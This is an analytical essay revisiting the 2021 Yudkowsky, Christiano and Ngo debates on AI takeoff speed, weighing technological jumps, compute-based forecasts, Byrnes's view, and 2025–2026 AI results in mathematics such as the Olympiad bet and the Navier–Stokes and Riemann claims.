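In AI Impacts' data, the size of a jump depends heavily on which quantity is measured. Airspeed records made only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years. But the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by centuries' worth of progress in 1919. Grace explains how steady progress produced that jump. The Wrights' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes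 couldn't compete until they had a range of about 1,600 miles, and by then they crossed about four times as fast as the liners.

General AI could appear in the same way if an AI needs every skill of a research group before it can replace the group. By the time it acquired the last skill, many of its other skills could be far above human level.

Such jumps can be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets get faster could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons delivery once rockets had enough range to make the crossing.

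Bensinger objected that technologies differ in how weak their first versions are. The first aeroplane barely flew, but the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives were only about twice as powerful. He thought a technology's physical properties mostly determine this, so we can't infer from aeroplanes how weak the first general AI will be. Direct evidence about AI is more useful than any number of examples from other technologies.

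### AI before and after 2021

AI Impacts looked at two well-known episodes in AI and found that neither included a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace. The ratings of the best chess programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without such a jump. AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals, but its lead was worth less than ten years of progress at the pace of the previous two years, and two years is a very short period from which to estimate a trend.

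Sempere thought GPT-3 might have been a jump, and readers of his post argued about it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the largest language model before it, released only a few months earlier, had 17 billion. One reader replied that OpenAI had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, so any jump was in spending. The same reader considered a secret government project costing $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Even that would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computing power used for AI was growing so quickly.

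AI Impacts would not have counted such a project as a jump. This is a weakness of measuring jumps in years. Something that improves tenfold every year has to become ten billion times better at once to jump ten years ahead. A lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore compatible with changes that most people would find very sudden. Another reader thought smooth graphs were beside the point and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs.

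Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is probably the most useful general measure of AI progress since 2021. It combines many tests into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. The best score has risen fairly steadily, and faster since 2024. This looks more like a change of pace than a jump. Older technologies have also changed pace. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles an hour each year before 1956 and by about 129 a year afterwards.

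Scores on single tests have sometimes risen sharply. For example, the best AI systems scored near zero at first on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles they have to work out without instructions, and their scores then rose very quickly.

The design of a test can produce such a rise even if AI improves at a constant rate. Suppose a test has 100 puzzles, and an AI's ability starts at zero and grows by ten points a year. The AI solves a puzzle once its ability matches the puzzle's difficulty. If the difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it solves ten more puzzles each year for ten years. If they all lie between 68 and 72, it solves none for almost seven years and then all 100 in under five months.

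Test designers often create this second situation without meaning to. They look for problems that people find easy and current AI can't solve, so the first scores are close to zero and have a lot of room to rise suddenly. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. A program that helps the model keep track of what it has tried can raise the score a great deal with no change to the model.

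Tests can also hide a jump. Once a system gets everything right, its score can't rise any further, even if the system improves. A combined index may barely move when one ability changes. In a plain average of 40 tests, a rise from 0 to 100 per cent on one test adds only 2.5 points, and Epoch's more careful method can't detect an ability that none of its tests require. If the decisive ability is forming new concepts in an unfamiliar science, it could appear suddenly while a general index stayed on trend.

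Cotra had suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano choose a set of tests and bet on how many would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms. He expected most measurable trends to continue, partly because developers work to raise published scores. He thought people would be harder to fool when they judged a system's intelligence for themselves. A steady index therefore fits Christiano's view well but is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

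### How the 2021 forecasts look now

Yudkowsky and Christiano could both forecast the first few years after 2021 by extending existing trends, which has made their debate hard to score.

More recently on LessWrong, one reader who had reread part of the transcripts thought Christiano looked mildly better. He had predicted more investment and revenue before general AI, and smoother improvement in programming. The same reader noted that Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions and had won his bet with Christiano about the mathematics Olympiad.

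Others answered that the main disagreement is still untested because it concerns AI much more advanced than today's. World output has not begun a four-year doubling, let alone a one-year one. One of them was mildly surprised that progress has been so smooth so far, but would still bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions about takeoff will prove wrong.

Readers also disagree about how fast a fast takeoff was supposed to be. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a rise to far beyond human ability "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Some now argue that he would be vindicated if models went from barely reasoning to being beyond human comprehension within a few years, but that would be much slower than the rise he described then.

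Christiano may have become less confident in a slow takeoff. In a comment from the earlier debate, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2026, a forum commenter who had talked to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave a slow takeoff only a 40 per cent chance by his own economic test. If this second-hand report is accurate, he has gone from thinking a slow takeoff likely to thinking it slightly less likely than not.

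He could have changed his mind about this without expecting AI's abilities to jump, because the test also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls the test arbitrary and sees no reason to treat the worlds that pass it as a separate group. He would rather discuss particular milestones.

In the original debate, Christiano came close to naming a milestone when he said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year in revenue. Nothing like that has happened. The leading AI companies have spent many times $1 billion, and their revenue has grown over several years from products that were already selling.

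## Would harder science mean later general AI, with more narrow AI first?

Companies are already selling AI products, but general AI does not exist yet. Ngo's second conclusion was that the period between the two would last longer than he had thought. That follows from the difficulty of invention only if an AI that can invent needs something developers were not already going to give it. It might need more of what they already use, such as bigger models and longer training, or an idea nobody has had.

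### How long a delay?

Forecasters often measure the distance to general AI in effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that does the same job with half the computing power doubles it. If general AI needs *M* times more effective compute than a forecaster supposed, and effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, general AI will arrive log *M* / log *g* years later than forecast:

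| How much more it needs | Delay if effective compute grows tenfold a year | Delay if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| 10,000 times | 4 years | 8.4 years |
| 1 million times | 6 years | 12.6 years |

Someone who decides that general AI is 100 times harder should therefore move their forecast by only two to four years.

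Recent growth has been closer to tenfold a year. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives roughly seven- to tenfold growth a year. But much of it came from spending more on each generation of models, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever. If general AI is a million times harder and growth drops from tenfold to threefold a year after two years, the delay is about ten years instead of six.

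No such calculation works for a missing idea, because nobody knows even roughly how likely researchers are to find it in a given year. Even if the chance were known to be 5 per cent a year, they would have a 23 per cent chance of finding it within five years and a 36 per cent chance of still not having it after twenty. An idea could also make the compute estimates irrelevant. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit general AI onto a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred years or a thousand.

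Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether the field had recently had an idea of this size. Yudkowsky said that neural networks had been stuck at a few layers until about 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found a way to train deeper ones. He expected something to replace today's training methods too, if the world lasted another ten or twenty years. Ngo thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades, even while most AI researchers ignored them, but he was unsure of the history. Even on Yudkowsky's account, six years passed between the 2006 work and AlexNet's victory, so a breakthrough can take years to have a large effect.

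### Davidson's model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a model to forecast a three-year takeoff, measured from 20 per cent to full automation of cognitive tasks. The model starts with the effective compute needed to train general AI. Davidson put this at around 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, about a trillion times his figure for the largest training runs of 2022. He also estimated the gap, which is how many times more compute full automation needs than 20 per cent automation.

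He had little evidence about the gap. AI in 2022 seemed far from automating 20 per cent of tasks, so he assumed that this level needed at least 1,000 times more compute, which left a gap of at most a billion-fold. People of modest ability can do many jobs with brains nearly as large as anyone else's, which suggests a gap of less than tenfold, but AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's, so the gap could be larger. He settled on a wide range, with about 10,000-fold most likely.

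The length of the takeoff equals the gap, measured in tenfold steps, divided by the average speed at which AI crosses it. Growing investment and AI's help with research both raise that speed. In Davidson's central scenario, general AI arrives around 2043.

In a model like this, the effect of making AI harder depends on which tasks become harder. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until AI can automate 20 per cent of tasks, and AI then crosses a 10,000-fold gap in three years:

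| What needs 100 times more compute | 20 per cent automation | Length of takeoff | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | On time | 3 years | On time |
| Both levels | 2 years late | 3 years | 2 years late |
| Only full automation | On time | 4.5 years | 1.5 years late |
| Only 20 per cent automation | 2 years late | 1.5 years | 6 months late |

Ngo's two conclusions occur together only in the bottom row, where AI isn't much use for most work until it is nearly general. But inventing nanotechnology would presumably be among the last tasks AI learns. Making only those last tasks harder delays general AI and makes the takeoff longer rather than sharper.

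Davidson's reasoning about the gap similarly implies that an early arrival of general AI would tend to bring a short takeoff. If general AI needed only 10³⁰ operations, his argument would allow a gap of at most 1,000-fold.

The model leaves out missing ideas by design. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that it assumes AI improves continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. Its training requirement also came from estimates of how much computation a human brain does, and Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were worthless. Nobody would estimate a computer's electricity use from a brain's, because the two are so different, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

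Davidson's dates now look too late. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034, but by 2025 large technology companies were already spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. According to Sarma and colleagues, updating models of this kind with newer data gives a date of about 2030 for general AI.

Epoch AI's GATE, a newer model published in 2025, combines forecasts of AI's abilities with a model of how automation spreads through the economy. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its model in December 2025. That model relies heavily on the length of the programming tasks AI agents can complete. Researchers can measure this now, whereas Davidson had to guess what share of all tasks AI could do.

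### The case that no idea is missing

Under Amodei's scaling view, general AI does not require another idea as important as deep learning. In 2020, he and other researchers reported that language models' prediction errors shrink steadily as developers add computing power and data. This pattern has since held over several orders of magnitude. People who share his view see no reason for it to stop at any particular size, and expect artificial training data to help when human writing runs out. They also point out that the same basic method has produced models that can program, do mathematics and answer medical questions.

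Amodei expects models that are good at programming and research to help build their successors. In January 2026, he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it, but Yudkowsky was still not convinced that a much larger GPT would think like a person.

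Even if a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, we can't tell from that which abilities it will gain. If every doubling of computing power reduced the error by 3 per cent, a thousandfold increase would reduce it by about 26 per cent, but we still wouldn't know whether the resulting model could found a new science. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do well on genuinely unfamiliar problems. Amodei's own forecast, which has a deadline of January 2028, is another test.

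Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. He has proposed a different design that learns abstract descriptions of what it observes. In 2024, he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that present AI could invent its own replacement. Hard science could delay general AI most directly in this way, because general AI is itself an invention. If inventing it takes deep thought and narrow AI can't think deeply, people will have to find the missing idea, and narrow AI will help only with the rest of the work. But the difficulty of nanotechnology is weak evidence that inventing general AI takes deep thought. Nanotechnologists struggle partly because their experiments are slow and their instruments poor, whereas AI researchers can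 test many ideas on a computer within hours.

### Byrnes expects a late and very sharp takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts strong versions of both of Ngo's conclusions. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different method will, probably in 5 to 25 years. Once that method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects this stage to last at most two years, and possibly almost no time.

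His main evidence is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in our genome, and people have used it, without any redesign, to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that there is a fairly simple way to learn and reason that AI researchers have not found. He guesses that training an AI of human ability this way could take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, and could perhaps be done on a single gaming graphics card.

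Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. This made them useful quickly, but he doubts they can get far beyond what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without having a full one to copy, and he says a language model with no grammatical language in its training would never do that. An AI that learned more like people do would have to work everything out for itself, so he expects it to seem unimpressive for a long time, then surpass human ability with little further research, as AlphaZero did at Go.

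If he is right, narrow AI's capabilities are limited in the way Ngo's two conclusions require. Language models would get cheaper and more common while people waited for general AI, but they would still fall short of it.

The delay is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. He says he will not argue in the post for his belief that language models will fall short, and his date range is a guess. He also admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which show that people can overlook a useful idea for years. But suitcases are a weak comparison for AI, because they did not have thousands of well-paid engineers trying to improve them.

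A commenter on the post argues for a gradual takeoff. They expect an inefficient version of the new method to come first, and think developers will combine it with language models and let it imitate people too. Simple ideas can also take years to exploit. The commenter estimates that a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes language models work, yet researchers needed years to get this far.

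The author also questions the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computing power than play at a skilled human's level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. But if Byrnes's method really needs only one graphics card, a company could use hundreds of cards the next day.

The reply's best point is that companies would use the method before it was efficient enough to run on one card. A large data centre could run an early version that needed 1,000 times more computing power than the finished one. If the method became three times more efficient each year, the early version would appear more than six years before the efficient one. Byrnes's view requires nearly all of that improvement to happen within two years, or before anyone notices that the method works. He thinks the large literature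 on the brain would help researchers fill in the details quickly. That is possible, but he has little evidence for it, and the history of language models suggests otherwise.

### What narrow AI does with the extra time

If general AI takes a long time to arrive, its effect on the world depends on what narrow AI does in the meantime. Ngo expected people to find ever cleverer ways to combine narrow systems. Christiano goes further and expects gradual progress, with increasingly capable AI doing much of what general AI would do before general AI arrives.

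Yudkowsky expected narrow AI to make some people rich and leave the economy much as it was. In his conversation with Ngo, he predicted that businesses would use it in loosely regulated areas, such as AI companions, instead of trying to build houses or practise medicine. He thought output could already be twice as large if the law let people build houses and hire workers freely. Narrow AI might raise potential output from double to quadruple the current level, he said, but the law would still block it. He also saw no reason for a company to attempt something hard and probably fail when it could more easily make $36 billion from companions.

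So far Ngo has been right that narrow systems would do more and more, although developers have relied less on combining specialised programs than he suggested. They have mostly built broad language models and connected them to search engines, calculators and other software. These models still can't do the full range of human intellectual work, but they can do far more of it than AlphaFold could, which favours the gradual view.

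Yudkowsky underestimated the ambition of large companies, which have not taken a few billion dollars in profit and stopped. Their spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 was more than eight times his figure of $36 billion. Data centres create a great deal of demand for steel, copper and electricity, but that demand does not show that AI has made anyone better at mining or steelmaking.

He has been more accurate about output. World output grew by a little over 3 per cent in 2025, a fairly ordinary rate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, but a study of the Danish labour market through early 2024 found almost no overall effect. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster but actually took 19 per cent longer, though the tools have improved since then.

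The METR trial fits Yudkowsky's forecast better than his explanation. Governments regulate software far less than housing or medicine, so if law were the main obstacle, programmers should have been among the first to benefit from AI. Those in the trial took longer to do their work with AI, even though no law was holding them back.

Narrow AI could still have a large effect later. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. A long wait for general AI would give businesses time to make similar changes for narrow AI. If general AI arrives within two or three years, the economy may well have barely adjusted to narrow AI by then.

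### Do late arrival and sharp takeoff go together?

Forecasts of general AI have moved much earlier, whichever definition forecasters use. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions, Sarma and colleagues report that users' median date went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey from 2022.

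These forecasts say little about takeoff. The following ones cover both:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling camp, in Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Fast, because AI speeds up AI research |
| Camp expecting a few new ideas, in the same report | The same | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Gradual |
| Camp expecting a radically new method, in the same report | The same | 2050s or later | Too early to say |
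| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks | About 2043 | About 3 years from 20 per cent automation |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Far better than people at working things out in nearly every field | 2030 to 2050 | 0 to 2 years |

Among the three camps, those that expect general AI sooner also expect a faster takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also writes that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably expect general AI later. Her reason seems to be that in a slow takeoff, AI can't improve itself quickly until machines have automated physical work such as making chips. That weak feedback would delay general AI as well as slow progress afterward.

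Byrnes is the clear exception. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, so expecting both a new method and a sudden rise, as he does, is unusual, at least among them.

Definitions can also create a false link between late arrival and a sharp takeoff. Cotra suspects that people who expect general AI within a year or two often mean something milder by it, which makes their takeoff look longer. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything AI will do each year, including that superintelligence will arrive in 2035, but one calls the AI of 2028 general and the other doesn't use the word until 2033. The second then forecasts a later arrival and a takeoff of two years instead of seven, even though they disagree only about what "general" means.

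The camps are simplified, and five forecasts are too few to measure a correlation. But the forecasts suggest that how forecasters should pair arrival time with takeoff speed depends on what they are unsure about. If they are mainly unsure how much AI will speed up its own development, general AI that comes late will probably also take off slowly. Ngo's pairing of late arrival with fast takeoff makes sense if they are mainly unsure whether an idea is missing, and if that idea would be hard to find but quick to exploit.

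## What does AI's progress in mathematics show?

Mathematics is a good place to look for signs that present AI lacks an idea. AI has advanced very quickly there, and both Ngo and Yudkowsky said in 2021 what they expected.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed mathematics by comparing it with Go. Ngo thought a sensible forecaster would have noticed that Go resembles chess and concluded that machines could play it with shallow thought. He used the same reasoning to make his guess about mathematics. Yudkowsky pointed out that the methods that worked for chess had failed at Go, so researchers had needed new ones. But he shared Ngo's sense that mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. Ngo expected mathematics to need new methods too, but a smaller change than the one between chess and Go. He remarked that they were not finding a strong disagreement.

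Yudkowsky said he would be astonished to learn that keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics is harder than developing nanotechnology. He would be about as surprised if a machine had built nanotechnology using trillions of thoughts too shallow for it to notice that humans exist.

He also made a riskier forecast. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce sensible, correct science papers, and he largely doubted that a GPT-5 with the same design and more training would either. If people did get such papers out of shallow systems within five years, by any means, he doubted that the systems would still be shallow. Those five years ended in late 2026, by which time AI was producing correct research papers in mathematics.

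### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about mathematics. In November 2021, they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of gold at 8 per cent, and the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4 per cent. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

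In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems. Both models missed the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. According to a reader's comment under his post, a prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

An AI winning gold is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won, the same person would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano thought it would also be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

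He wrote down in advance what he would conclude from a gold medal. It might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. He would take it as a sign that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts, and less on slow, smooth scaling. But he also thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

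Because of that caveat, an early surprise in mathematics need not count against the gradual view. But the caveat doesn't apply to the later results, because by 2025 the largest AI companies were competing to achieve them.

### Why cheap checking helps so much

Developers train these systems partly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to each problem, the program grades them, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct ones. The trained model can reason for hours before it answers. Users can also run it many times on one problem, or run many copies that exchange partial results.

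Some systems write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and learned from the ones it found. In 2024, it and a second program together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. The gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limits.

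Making many attempts at a proof helps only if someone can identify the correct ones, and the rarer those are, the more reliable the checking has to be. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one proof. On average, three of those attempts will be correct and 297 wrong. A human referee who wrongly accepted one bad proof in 20 would pass about 15 bad proofs along with the three good ones, while the proof checker Lean would pass only the three. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the same referee would accept about 500 bad proofs for every good one.

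Easy proof checking also relieves the shortage of examples that Yudkowsky thought AI could not fix. Even a weak model can generate useful samples of mathematics, because Lean can be used to check which of its proofs are correct. The rules of Go similarly determine who has won, so Ngo's comparison was good in this respect.

Binayak Dasgupta points out in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean. To test 300 designs for a molecular tool, someone has to simulate or build each one, and a simulation may be wrong. If easy checking caused much of the progress in mathematics, that progress is a poor guide to how soon AI will invent nanotechnology, even if the thinking is similar.

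### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

These scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. An AI can't get credit for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong, so the early score may have been too low. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the full set would be only about 9 per cent on the rest, so most of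 the rise must be real.

Unlike test questions, research problems may have no known answer, though even an "open" problem can turn out to have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, it had found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the main list of Erdős problems did not know about, which was useful but not a discovery.

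A year later, OpenAI published a much larger collection of results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

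Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

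Correct results can still be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate. The model would have made progress on about 16 per cent of the problems it tried if there were 2,000 failures, and about 4 per cent if there were 9,000.

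A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent on each problem, because extra attempts cost more but can raise the rate. An AI that solves 10 per cent of a set of problems on a single attempt could solve 41 per cent over five attempts, if the attempts were independent.

### How the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI paid a great deal more for its best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its rules accept either a proof that such flows always stay smooth or an example of one that breaks down, and the example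 may include an outside force.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an example in which a smooth force stirs a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a large group of AI agents found its result. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier ones, which concerned the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without friction). The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes looked promising, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to gather the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

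The successful group had about 10,000 agents. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean.

AI agents working on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, over 88 hours, or nearly 25 million a minute. If a thought takes 1,000 tokens, the agents had about 25,000 thoughts a minute, compared with 10,000 for the shallow scientist Yudkowsky imagined. Developers can therefore now buy thought on the scale he had in mind, though the quantity doesn't prove that the agents' thoughts were shallow.

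The agents did the detailed mathematics, but they relied on people to choose the problem, recognise that the Euler result made it more promising, and decide when the groups should share ideas.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Two other Millennium Problems saw major claims that autumn. OpenAI announced part of a solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Independent checking had reached different stages by the end of November 2026:

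| Claim | Date announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean proof is public; Clay's review continues |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Five outside physicists are satisfied; the written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Two Lean organisations have certified the statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Nobody outside can fully check it, because a data file is missing |

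The last claim comes from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Clay called the original problem "apparently" settled, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in its file, but people have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the group that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library examined both the statement and the proof, and certified them on 21 November. Hindustan Times later reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but it seems to have overlooked this certificate. James Maynard, a mathematician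 at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, although no person had read all 17 million lines of it.

Checking went wrong in another way with the Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

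There is strong outside evidence that the forced Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis are true. There is much less evidence about what ideas the proofs contain, and the argument about deep thought depends on those ideas.

### New concepts or known methods?

The Yang–Mills result is the clearest case of AI extending known methods. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believed that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled labour delayed the proof, and AI made up for that shortage.

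Mathematicians were also close to solving Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer of EPFL, a Swiss university, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising approach to the equations, using a part that others had often overlooked. Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach with Anthropic's models and solved a version of the Euler problem in August, according to Scientific American.

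Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on the pair's drafts. OpenAI denied this and said its proofs were significantly different. Even if its agents found their proofs independently, people had already made the problem much easier.

Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI's proof contains a new idea. Maynard told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the 166-page paper could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

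The Riemann proof is more likely to contain a new concept, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. However, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he can't yet explain. He expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

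AI may also have begun to choose its own questions, one of the steps Yudkowsky listed for inventing nanotechnology. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts. Some were very specific, and others went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. Asking a narrow question in an established field is still much easier than working out what questions to ask in a new one.

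None of these mathematicians has identified a new concept in an AI's proof, but they can barely read the proofs, so this is weak evidence that the proofs contain none. If someone rewrites the Riemann argument clearly, mathematicians could still find one.

### A result that both men expected

AI has solved famous problems in mathematics before inventing nanotechnology, as Ngo and Yudkowsky both predicted. Yudkowsky even used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. If, for illustration, Ngo had given this order of events a 90 per cent chance and Yudkowsky 95 per cent, someone who previously trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 51 to 49.

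The results are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that AI without much general intelligence would do worse at research than a person of quite low ability. Such a person could not prove any of these theorems, even if Alpöge chose the approach. Yudkowsky can answer that mathematics is shallower than the science he meant, or that these systems are no longer shallow. He had prepared both answers in 2021, but they have very different consequences.

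If mathematics doesn't require deep thinking, AI's progress in it is little evidence about nanotechnology, and Ngo's reasons for expecting a delay still hold. But if the systems have learned to think deeply, they did so through larger models, more training and more computation. That would support the scaling view and remove much of the reason to expect general AI later.

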